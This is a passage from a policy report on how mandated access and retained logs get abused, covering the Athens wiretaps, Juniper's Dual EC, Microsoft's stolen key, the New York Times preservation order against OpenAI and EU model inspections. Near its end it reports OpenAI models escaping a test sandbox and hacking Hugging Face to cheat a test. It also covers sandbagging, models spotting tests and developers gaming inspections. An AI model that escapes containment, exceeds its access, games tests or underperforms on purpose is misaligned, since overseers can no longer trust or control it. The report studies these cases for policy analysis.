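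In a letter to Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) disputed the importance of Dual EC, writing that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by it. That is a fair account of how the intruders got in, since Dual EC did not give them the source code access they needed, but a poor one of what they could do next. With Dual EC in place, they could open customers' encrypted traffic by changing little more than one constant. Checkoway and colleagues argue that in a product without such a feature, an intruder would have had to make much more extensive changes and run a greater risk of discovery.

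The intruders could do harm without Dual EC too, as they showed by adding a master password that let them take control of a device. But using the password left at least a small record on the device, which a skilled hacker would have had to delete. Dual EC mainly added secrecy, because someone could record traffic elsewhere on the network and decrypt it later without leaving any record.

Cisco and Microsoft also included Dual EC in some of their software but made other generators the default. The published standard exposed customers only where a company used the generator, so the pressure on Juniper to use it probably mattered more than the standard did. Poor security caused the rest of the exposure. For example, Juniper went three years without noticing that somebody had edited its code.

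Nobody knows how much harm resulted. No victim other than Juniper has come forward, and Juniper warned customers in 2015 that they could not tell whether anyone had read their traffic.

### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

The theft of a key from Microsoft is a useful comparison because, unlike all the cases so far, it did not involve a government that wanted access. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major hacks.

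When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, an identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The email system checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the signing key can forge tokens in other people's names without knowing their passwords.

A hacking group linked to the Chinese government had obtained one of these keys. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. The company had replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because the process had caused a major outage. It had no alert for aging keys. A flaw in Microsoft's software also allowed the key to open business and government accounts, which it should not have been able to do. Together, the unretired key and the flaw gave the hackers access to "essentially any Exchange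 Online account anywhere in the world".

The hackers used the stolen key selectively. The Board counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts that were compromised. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

No government had asked Microsoft to keep this key, so none of the harm came from an access mandate. One theft could reach so many people because access was concentrated in a single key, and it succeeded because security was poor. The Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Security researchers link the same group to a similar theft in 2011, when intruders at the security company RSA took the secret keys behind login devices that tens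 of millions of people used.

These thefts undermine Ray Ozzie's argument that a company trusted with a master key for software updates could also guard keys for unlocking phones. Microsoft, one of the world's richest and most experienced software companies, lost a key of comparable importance without noticing.

An extra key adds to the risk even if a company already holds keys that are just as dangerous. If each key independently has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, a company with two has a 1.99 percent chance of losing at least one. A supporter of escrow might argue that one more key makes little difference, but that would be true only if the new key were much better protected than the existing ones or could open much less.

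Microsoft was also able to limit the damage by cancelling the key and every pass derived from it within 11 days of hearing from the State Department. Almost at once, it saw the hackers go back to sending deceptive emails in the hope of regaining access. An escrow agent could not limit the damage this way, because cancelling an escrowed decryption key does not protect messages that a thief has already recorded.

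### When nobody can see who used the access

The State Department noticed the theft because its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log of who had opened items in the department's mailboxes. Most customers did not have that log, because Microsoft supplied it only to those who paid for a premium service. The Commerce Department learned that it was a victim when Microsoft called a week later.

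This supports Daniel Kahn Gillmor's point that theft of a signing key is easier to discover than theft of a decryption key. The hackers had to present each forged pass to Microsoft's own servers, so every use left evidence for anyone with access to the right log. But standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started before May 15, 2023, the date Microsoft gave. The company investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key and could not prove any of them. In September 2023 it published the theory it thought most likely, and six months later it conceded that it had no evidence for that theory.

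In the Athens case, investigators will probably never identify the culprits because records are missing. The exchanges kept logs of technicians' commands for only five days because Vodafone wanted the storage space for billing data. During the investigation, the company upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchanges' management system. The upgrades wiped the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups. It also destroyed one site's visitors' book under a routine six-month rule. The Greek privacy regulator fined Vodafone 76 million euros in December 2006.

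The management program that Vodafone had not bought might not have caught the eavesdroppers. They kept their targets off the exchange's official list of wiretaps, so an auditor who compared that list with the court orders could have found nothing wrong. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest two better checks. One is to send the records to a separate computer that an intruder in the exchange cannot alter. The other is to look at ordinary call data, in which calls to the eavesdroppers' phones would have repeatedly coincided with calls on the tapped phones. Vodafone already had that data and used such data for marketing.

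Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze and Steven Bellovin, who had both signed the 1997 report, saw the affair as proof that intercept functions attract abuse, and that Bellovin also stressed the importance of logs and procedures.

Records matter more for a wiretap than for most computer systems because the target is not supposed to notice it. A bank customer will complain about a missing payment, but a person whose phone is tapped illegally won't notice anything to complain about. If the body that runs the system keeps no independent record of its use, there may be nobody who can tell an illegal tap from a legal one. The European Commission's power to have AI developers disable logging while it inspects a model raises the same question of whether anyone could detect misuse.

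### Access systems with no known break-in

Most access systems have had no publicly reported breach. Telephone companies worldwide run intercept systems, and few have reported an intrusion. The keys used to sign the top level of the internet's domain name directory since 2010 have had no known theft. That is encouraging, but those keys are used slowly and infrequently, which makes them easier to protect than escrowed keys would be.

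A much longer record comes from a secret system, described in lecture slides from UC San Diego. The CIA and West German intelligence rigged cipher machines that dozens of countries used from the 1950s to the 2000s, so that the two agencies could read the messages. Employees of the manufacturer thought the algorithms "always looked fishy", and rumours circulated for decades before journalists confirmed them in 2020. There is no public report that a third country found and exploited the weakness, but a country that was reading other governments' messages this way would have had good reason to keep quiet.

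How reassuring it is to have no reported breaches depends on how many breaches become public. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a keyholder has a 1 percent chance of a breach each year, or 9.6 percent over ten years, and that half of all breaches eventually become public. After ten years without a report, the chance that an undisclosed breach has already happened is 0.048 ÷ 0.952, or about 5 percent. If only one breach in five becomes public, the chance is 7.8 percent, not much below the original 9.6 percent.

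The share of such intrusions that become known is uncertain, but these cases suggest that it is not high, because with slightly better luck the intruders might have stayed hidden in all three. A faulty update exposed the Athens eavesdroppers, and an optional log exposed the hackers at Microsoft. Juniper's own review found the changed constant, but only after more than three years and two break-ins that the company had misunderstood.

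The known cases can also overstate the risk, because reporters write about wiretapped prime ministers and not about intercept systems that work properly. Nobody publishes a count of the systems in operation, so no one can calculate a yearly risk from a handful of known failures. The cases do establish that capable intruders target access systems and central keys, and that the operators can be the last to find out.

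## Orders and laws that make AI companies keep logs

The intruders in Athens and at Microsoft exploited access that already existed. Requiring an AI company to keep its logs doesn't create another way in, but it leaves more for an intruder to take. How much more depends on what the records contain. User conversations, the main subject of court disputes, can include anything people tell a chatbot. The test and incident records that the new AI laws mostly cover describe how a model behaved and what went wrong.

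### The New York Times order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build their AI models. Other news organisations brought similar suits. The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for people who have not paid to read them. Any evidence of this would be in users' conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI (2025) said in a June 2025 court filing that it normally stores a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then purges it within 30 days. It said users can also open a "temporary chat", which disappears when they close it. According to the filing, when companies build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), OpenAI normally keeps the logs for 30 days.

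In January 2025 the news organisations asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the case, to stop these deletions. Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. On May 12 the news organisations tried again, accusing OpenAI of destroying data. Wang granted the request the next day, before OpenAI had replied. Wang's *Order* (2025) required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

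OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. It also did not affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never logs their prompts or the answers and so had nothing to preserve.

OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited team of its lawyers and security staff could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The news organisations did not receive the chats. Wang said at a hearing in May that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

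The preservation order lasted 136 days. In October, the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty under it as of September 26, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the chats of accounts linked to about 90 web domains, many of them small news sites.

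There is no public report that anyone stole or leaked the preserved chats. As with the telephone intercept systems, that is only mildly reassuring.

### Why the plaintiffs wanted deleted chats

The news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete the conversation. OpenAI answered that they had no evidence of this, or even that ordinary users read articles this way. It said it already had tens of billions of conversations to sample from, and that the plaintiffs had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the extra data would be irrelevant to their claims, which leaves at most 60 relevant chats in every million. The deletion argument was even weaker for API customers, who cannot pick out individual logs to delete.

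OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes Stein as calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

The news organisations' objection was statistically sound, because selective deletion can skew the rate among the chats that remain. Suppose that 100 chats in every million reproduce an article, and that users delete half of those but only a tenth of all other chats. The rate among the remaining chats is then about 56 per million. A larger sample would only measure that wrong rate more precisely, so having tens of billions of conversations did not solve the problem for OpenAI.

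But a random sample of one in a hundred deleted chats would probably have been enough to find out whether they differ from the rest, and the other 99 percent could have stayed deleted. Wang asked for a comparison of this kind and endorsed OpenAI's proposal for one, but kept the full order in force in the meantime. The results are blacked out in the public court papers.

The stronger the plaintiffs' argument for preserving deleted chats, the more harm a leak of those chats would do. If people tend to delete what they want to hide, such as a copied article, a medical worry or an affair, then a store of only deleted chats is more sensitive than a random store of the same size.

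### The sample of 20 million conversations

The conversations that did reach outsiders came instead from consumer chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business, months before Wang's order. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) explains that the company drew them at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024.

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The news organisations later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, at most 0.2 percent of the tens of billions it held. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this because the other chats could also help show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, which matters to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use.

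Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that Stein recognised users' "sincere" privacy interests but found that the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting the material's use protected them well enough. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein said the case differed because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

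That differs from a wiretap, whose target does not know that anyone else is listening. The difference matters less to the harm a leak would cause, since a user who told ChatGPT about a divorce probably did not expect a newspaper's consultants to read about it.

Removing identifying details from ordinary conversation is also difficult. According to The Decoder, the chats often ran to more than 5,000 words and could include addresses or passwords. OpenAI's first version of the sample, produced in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions. Wang compared that figure with 15.4 million logs, an average of more than 1,200 redactions each, and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. Lighter redaction makes the chats more useful to researchers but makes people easier to recognise, sometimes from the story alone.

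A Times spokesperson denied that the request put users' privacy at risk, according to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, says that it limited copying and printing, and that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in a separate case, a precedent the Times had used against OpenAI. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

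### Whether OpenAI kept what it was told to keep

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. They allege that the company kept deleting chats despite Wang's order and had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20 million sample because the originals were gone (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs so that nobody could search them, while telling the court that building a search system would be slow and costly. Throughout that time, they say, the company had 78 million searchable chats with identifying details already removed.

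OpenAI had told the court in June 2025 that it was preserving the text of consumer chats and API logs. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its reply to the motion, accused the news organisations of trying to "rewrite history". The motion's allegations are one side's, but Wang too had said in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied with the May order. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November the wider case was still awaiting a ruling on whether it could be decided without a trial.

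Two years of litigation had not established what OpenAI had kept or could search. A safety regulator would face the same problem and would usually have less time and fewer lawyers to resolve it.

### Laws that require records

The EU's AI Act has the broadest logging rule. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who can have a loan, and not to most ordinary chatbots. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

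The EU AI Act requires logs that help people spot risks and monitor how a system works, but these need not be transcripts. It is most specific about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result. A leak of those records could do more harm than a leak of many chats, because the records can show where somebody was.

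These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but lawmakers postponed them. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission began enforcing the separate rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, including the duty to document and report serious incidents.

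California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish the safety framework they follow and a summary of their risk assessments for each new model. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

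The five-year rule therefore applies to the passages that the developer thought most dangerous to reveal or most valuable to keep secret. The rule probably adds little risk, because a developer would normally keep the full version of its safety report anyway. The section does not specify how securely the developer must store these passages.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). From 2027 the state's emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries. The office will gradually accumulate incident reports from every major developer, which will be as attractive to thieves as the FBI's surveillance records.

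The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have made large developers keep test results detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Under the amended act, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

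The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has asked AI companies for records they already have. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena doesn't set how long a company must keep future logs, but a company that receives one generally has to stop deleting the records it covers. Handing over those records also puts a second copy on a government computer that the company cannot protect.

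| Rule | What the company keeps | For how long | Does it include users' conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times order | Chats due for deletion | New chats added for 136 days; most of the store kept after that | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An automatic record of events | At least six months | Sometimes, depending on the system |
| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | Five years | Not normally |
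| New York's bill as first passed | Safety plans and detailed test results | The life of the model plus five years | Not normally |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy | Until the investigation ends | Possibly, in incident files |

A stolen test report mainly hurts the developer and, if it describes a working attack, the people that attack could harm. Much of the report also goes out of date. Instructions for bypassing a 2026 model's safeguards will be of little use in 2031 if nobody still runs that model, though a description of how a model helped design a weapon could stay dangerous. Stolen conversations hurt the people who wrote them, and details such as a divorce or a diagnosis are still private five years later.

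Incident files can contain both kinds of record. If a user asks a chatbot for help with an attack, the report will probably quote the conversation. A developer can keep less of the conversation by copying only the relevant exchange into the file and deleting the rest on the usual schedule. This is easier when a law requires incident records than when a court orders the company to save everything.

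### Leaks of AI conversations

AI companies have exposed many conversations through their own security mistakes, without any government involvement. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. Early in 2026 the news site 404 Media reported a much larger exposure at Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to other companies' models. Its makers had misconfigured their database, so a researcher could read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people.

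Other chats became public through sharing features. In July 2025 Fast Company found about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had ticked a box that made a shared chat discoverable, probably often without realising what that meant. OpenAI soon removed the option. The next month Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pressing Grok's share button created a public web page, with no warning that strangers might find it.

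Suppliers are another weak point. OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The attacker got API customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats.

Staff and contractors can also read conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that in September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI lets outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The court has not tested that claim. Insiders with routine access were also a concern with key recovery.

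Carelessness, confusing buttons and a hacked supplier caused these five leaks, not a duty to keep records. But how long a careless company keeps logs affects how much it exposes. DeepSeek's open database held logs going back only to January 6, about three weeks before Wiz found it. If a law had required DeepSeek to keep six months of logs in the same database, the leak could have affected far more people.

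Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that if OpenAI really cared about privacy, it would not have collected so much data to begin with. OpenAI needs to store some chats so that users can return to them, but that does not mean it needed the tens of billions that were available for the news organisations to sample.

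### What longer storage adds

Unlike key escrow, Wang's order created no new means of access. It mainly made OpenAI keep for longer what the company could already read.

The order still greatly increased the number of deleted chats OpenAI held. OpenAI normally keeps deleted chats for about 30 days before purging them. By September 26 the order had added 136 days' worth, for a total of 166. If users deleted chats at a steady rate, a thief who copied all the deleted chats would have got about five and a half times the usual number.

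The longer a company keeps a chat, the more chances a thief has to take it. Suppose again that a store has a 1 percent chance of a breach each year. A chat that OpenAI purges after 30 days has about a 0.08 percent chance of being in the store during a breach. A chat kept for two years has about a 2 percent chance, which is 24 times as high. The real difference is probably smaller, since a locked store that few people can open should be safer than the systems staff use every day.

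For most users, the order made little difference. OpenAI already kept undeleted chats indefinitely, and a thief who got into the main store would have found tens of billions of conversations with or without the order. The order harmed people who had chosen to delete their chats. They had something close to forward secrecy after a 30-day delay, and the order took it away without most of them knowing.

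The answers to the four questions drawn from the 1997 report are mostly reassuring. OpenAI announced the order on its website, no outsider held the stored logs, and nobody had to deliver anything within two hours. Only the breadth of the order resembles what the cryptographers feared. It covered hundreds of millions of people because a few might have copied articles.

### Services that keep no readable logs

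A logging rule would require a service that stores nothing to start storing data, not just to store it for longer. The simplest such service has a zero-retention policy, under which the company's computers process prompts in readable form but do not log them. Customers have to trust the company to follow the policy, and a dishonest employee could break it.

A secure enclave gives a stronger assurance. In a typical design, a private conversation goes through these steps:

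1. The user's device asks the server's hardware for a signed statement identifying the software inside the enclave.
2. The device compares this with a published list and refuses to continue if the software is unfamiliar.
3. It encrypts the question with a key that only the enclave can use.
4. The enclave decrypts the question, runs the model and encrypts the answer.
5. The software erases the question and the answer from its memory.

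Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works along these lines for requests too demanding for a phone. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the messaging app Signal, uses the approach for whole conversations. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it was working on encryption that would keep ChatGPT messages "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". It planned to look for misuse automatically and pass only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers.

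If a law required readable logs of every conversation, the operator of an enclave service would have to change its software to send a copy outside the enclave. A user's device could detect the change, which is better than the hidden access governments wanted in the 1990s. But knowing about the copy would not help a user who had no lawful private service to switch to.

A universal logging rule would be the closest AI counterpart to export-grade encryption, since it would weaken private chat for everyone who used it. The logging might also last, as the short keys behind FREAK did, because companies would build billing, advertising and training around logs that the law first required.

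The rules adopted so far require much less than this. Wang's order applied only to data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, so it did not cover zero-retention customers. California requires safety documents and incident reports. The EU's rules for high-risk systems require those systems to create logs, but they still allow private processing, because the logs need not reproduce the text and the organisation using the system can keep them. An employer could screen job applications with a zero-retention model and store the log on its own computers, much as a company in the 1990s could keep spare keys to its own files.

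Customers care about retention, although it is hard to say how much. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the order a "massive competitive disadvantage" for OpenAI because API customers could move to a provider whose promises no court had overridden. The 1990s forecasts of lost sales used the same reasoning. OpenAI's consumer business did not visibly suffer. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2025 and more than a billion weekly users of its models a year later. Business customers are a better test of whether retention drives customers away, but many could get an exemption by asking for zero retention, which may be why they did not leave in large numbers.

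There is a reasonable case for some logging even on private services. If an AI agent damages a company's systems, investigators need to know what it did and in what order. A provider with no records also can't notice one person spreading a dangerous project over hundreds of innocent-looking chats. An automatic filter inside the enclave would catch some of this, but it has to detect the danger at the time, while someone with a log can review the records once the danger is known.

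Lawmakers could meet part of that need without transcripts. They could ask for logs of an agent's actions, which matter most when something breaks, but not of private conversations. Or they could allow encrypted logs whose keys several holders share. An enclave could also record which version of a model responded and whether a safety filter blocked the response. Those records would help explain a faulty update without storing anything the user wrote.

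## The European Commission's power to inspect AI models

Even a developer that keeps good records decides most of what goes into them. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission look beyond those records and examine a general-purpose model itself, with the same depth of access as the developer's own engineers. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the inspectors do, although the same law requires companies with high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months.

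The Commission's power to inspect AI models is effectively a login of its own, unless inspectors take away a copy of the weights. The rules do not clearly forbid that.

### From a request for documents to a fine

The law itself is short. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online edition that includes the amendments of 2026, has seven brief paragraphs. Most of the procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026. An inspection would go roughly like this:

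1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks the developer for documents under a separate power, Article 91. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's tests and safeguards.
2. The office consults the AI Board, a group of national representatives. It can then start an evaluation if the documents do not settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists.
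3. The Commission adopts a decision giving the legal basis, the purpose, the kind of access it wants and the deadline. It can set minimum speeds, so a developer cannot stall the inspectors with a slow connection.
4. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can take them from its scientific panel or a standing list, or hire them under contract.
5. The developer provides access "without undue delay" and by the deadline. The law sets no standard number of days.
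6. If the Commission thinks the developer has broken the law, it sends its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages, and the Commission can then impose a fine.

According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, which include the largest developers. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros just for refusing access. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

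When the Commission is checking compliance, it must try to get what it needs from documents before it inspects a model, but it can go straight to an inspection when it is investigating a systemic risk. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) for model access to be a last resort in every case. The final regulation does not require this.

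### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. Anthropic and Google have reported similar incidents (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

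One complaint afterwards was that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. It is hard to confirm when officials first heard, but OpenAI did not publish its official report until August 26, more than a month after the attack. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), adds that safety experts found OpenAI's staff had noticed abnormal communications during testing in May and had let training continue. If that is right, OpenAI had the most useful warning about two months before the attack, and a regulator relying on voluntary reports would probably not have seen it.

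Asking for documents may not be enough either. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. A company under investigation has a reason to choose its documents carefully. If the answers to the formal requests also fall short, the Commission will have one of its two grounds for an inspection.

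That is a good case for allowing inspections, but it is less clear that Article 92 would have helped with this incident. The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's commentary argues that this leaves a gap for models still in testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers have raised the same objection. It would be harder for OpenAI to claim this exemption for Sol if it had already released the model. An inspection in June might have found the weakness in the test environment, but only if someone had given the Commission a reason to look. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower channel, which might provide such a reason next time.

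### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions. Huxiu's commentary reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

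Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But by early December it had not announced an inspection under Article 92, so there is no evidence yet about how well it protects what its inspectors see.

The evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, or about one for each company that later received a request. A unit that small will probably rely on outside experts for anything technical. They may well be better at the work than the unit's own staff, but each one gives a thief another person, and perhaps another computer, to target.

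### How far inside the inspectors can go

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Regulation 2026/1755 reads this broadly. Under Article 2(2) of the regulation, the Commission may ask for any of the following:

- the ability to send the model questions, as a customer would
- internal access and source code
- the model's weights
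- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model
- every level of access the developer gives its employees

Inspectors who can observe the activity inside a model may discover why it gave an answer, and those who can change that activity can test for hidden abilities. Access to the hosting infrastructure might also expose users' conversations, which inspectors rarely need for testing a model. The regulation does not expressly exclude these conversations from inspection.

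AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, objected that employees' access is an inconsistent standard for the Commission's access because it varies between developers. The objection has some force, since a company that lets hundreds of engineers download the weights would have to let the Commission download them too, while at a more careful company perhaps no single employee can. But the final regulation adds that the Commission's access "is not limited to" what employees have, so in principle the Commission could ask the more careful company for an exception to its own security rules.

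BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the weights removed from the list (BSA 2026). It argued that thieves and foreign governments already want them, that regulators elsewhere expect developers to guard them closely, and that countries with weaker security or rule of law would demand them too once the EU had. *Keys Under Doormats* raised a concern similar to the last one, about which countries' police would get access to messages.

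On the other side, Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that inspectors would miss some dangers if they could only ask questions. Uuk was writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and gave the example of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR, an independent testing organisation, warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model might have done badly on purpose. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

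METR's experience is good evidence that inspectors sometimes need to see inside a model, but not that they need to take the model away. BSA pointed out that the EU's voluntary code of practice lets outside evaluators work on the developer's premises or on secure hardware. Inspectors could probably do most of what Uuk wants under either arrangement, though the work would be slower and would depend on the developer's cooperation. BSA prefers controlled access through a programming interface, which would not be enough unless the interface also exposed the model's internal activity.

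BSA also wanted inspectors to view the system's state but not modify it, because it feared they would alter a model that customers were using. Testing a separate copy inside the developer's data centre would address that concern. The Commission kept the word "modify" but did not specify whether inspectors may modify a live system.

### Switching off the logs

Under Article 2(3) of the regulation, the Commission may require a developer to disable "any logging measures that could track or record" the Commission's access, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

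The clause is meant to stop developers from learning the test questions. If inspectors send a model 10,000 questions to find out whether it will help plan a cyberattack, a developer that reads them as they arrive could train the model to refuse those 10,000 and little else. The model would then pass without being much safer. Inspectors might also want to put the same questions to a rival's model later. Uuk called the clause "welcome and proportionate" for this reason.

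Disabling logs would not prevent every kind of cheating. Even without logs, a developer that knows which account belongs to the Commission could connect it to a more cautious version of the model. A model might also recognise a test on its own. Inspectors could catch the substitution by checking that they are testing the same weights customers use, so the case for hiding the questions from the developer is partly also a case for deeper access.

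With those logs off, the developer loses the record that would expose an intruder. If someone stole an inspector's password, the developer's security staff would normally notice a login from an unusual place or a large download, but without the logs they might see nothing. In Greece, missing records will probably keep investigators from ever identifying the eavesdroppers.

An inspector might also be dishonest. BSA objected that without logs, a developer could not verify that the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose. Logs could also protect honest inspectors. If a model's weights appeared online a month after an inspection and the developer blamed the Commission, a log could clear the inspectors. Without one, neither side could prove what had happened.

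CCIA Europe also raised a legal problem. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, which ordinarily includes logging. Data protection authorities and financial regulators may also expect companies to keep such records. The regulation does not specify which duty takes precedence. It is also addressed to the developer, but many models run on another company's cloud, and that company might still keep its own logs. Those logs would help catch a thief, but they could defeat the purpose of the clause if the developer could read them.

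Much of this conflict disappears if the developer hides the inspectors' questions but records how much data leaves. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and each of the 10,000 questions, with its answer, comes to 10,000 characters, the whole test is about 100 megabytes, one ten-thousandth of the size of the weights. A meter that recorded only volume would therefore reveal a theft of the weights without recording the test's contents. It would work less well if inspectors also exported recordings of the model's internal activity, which can be very large.

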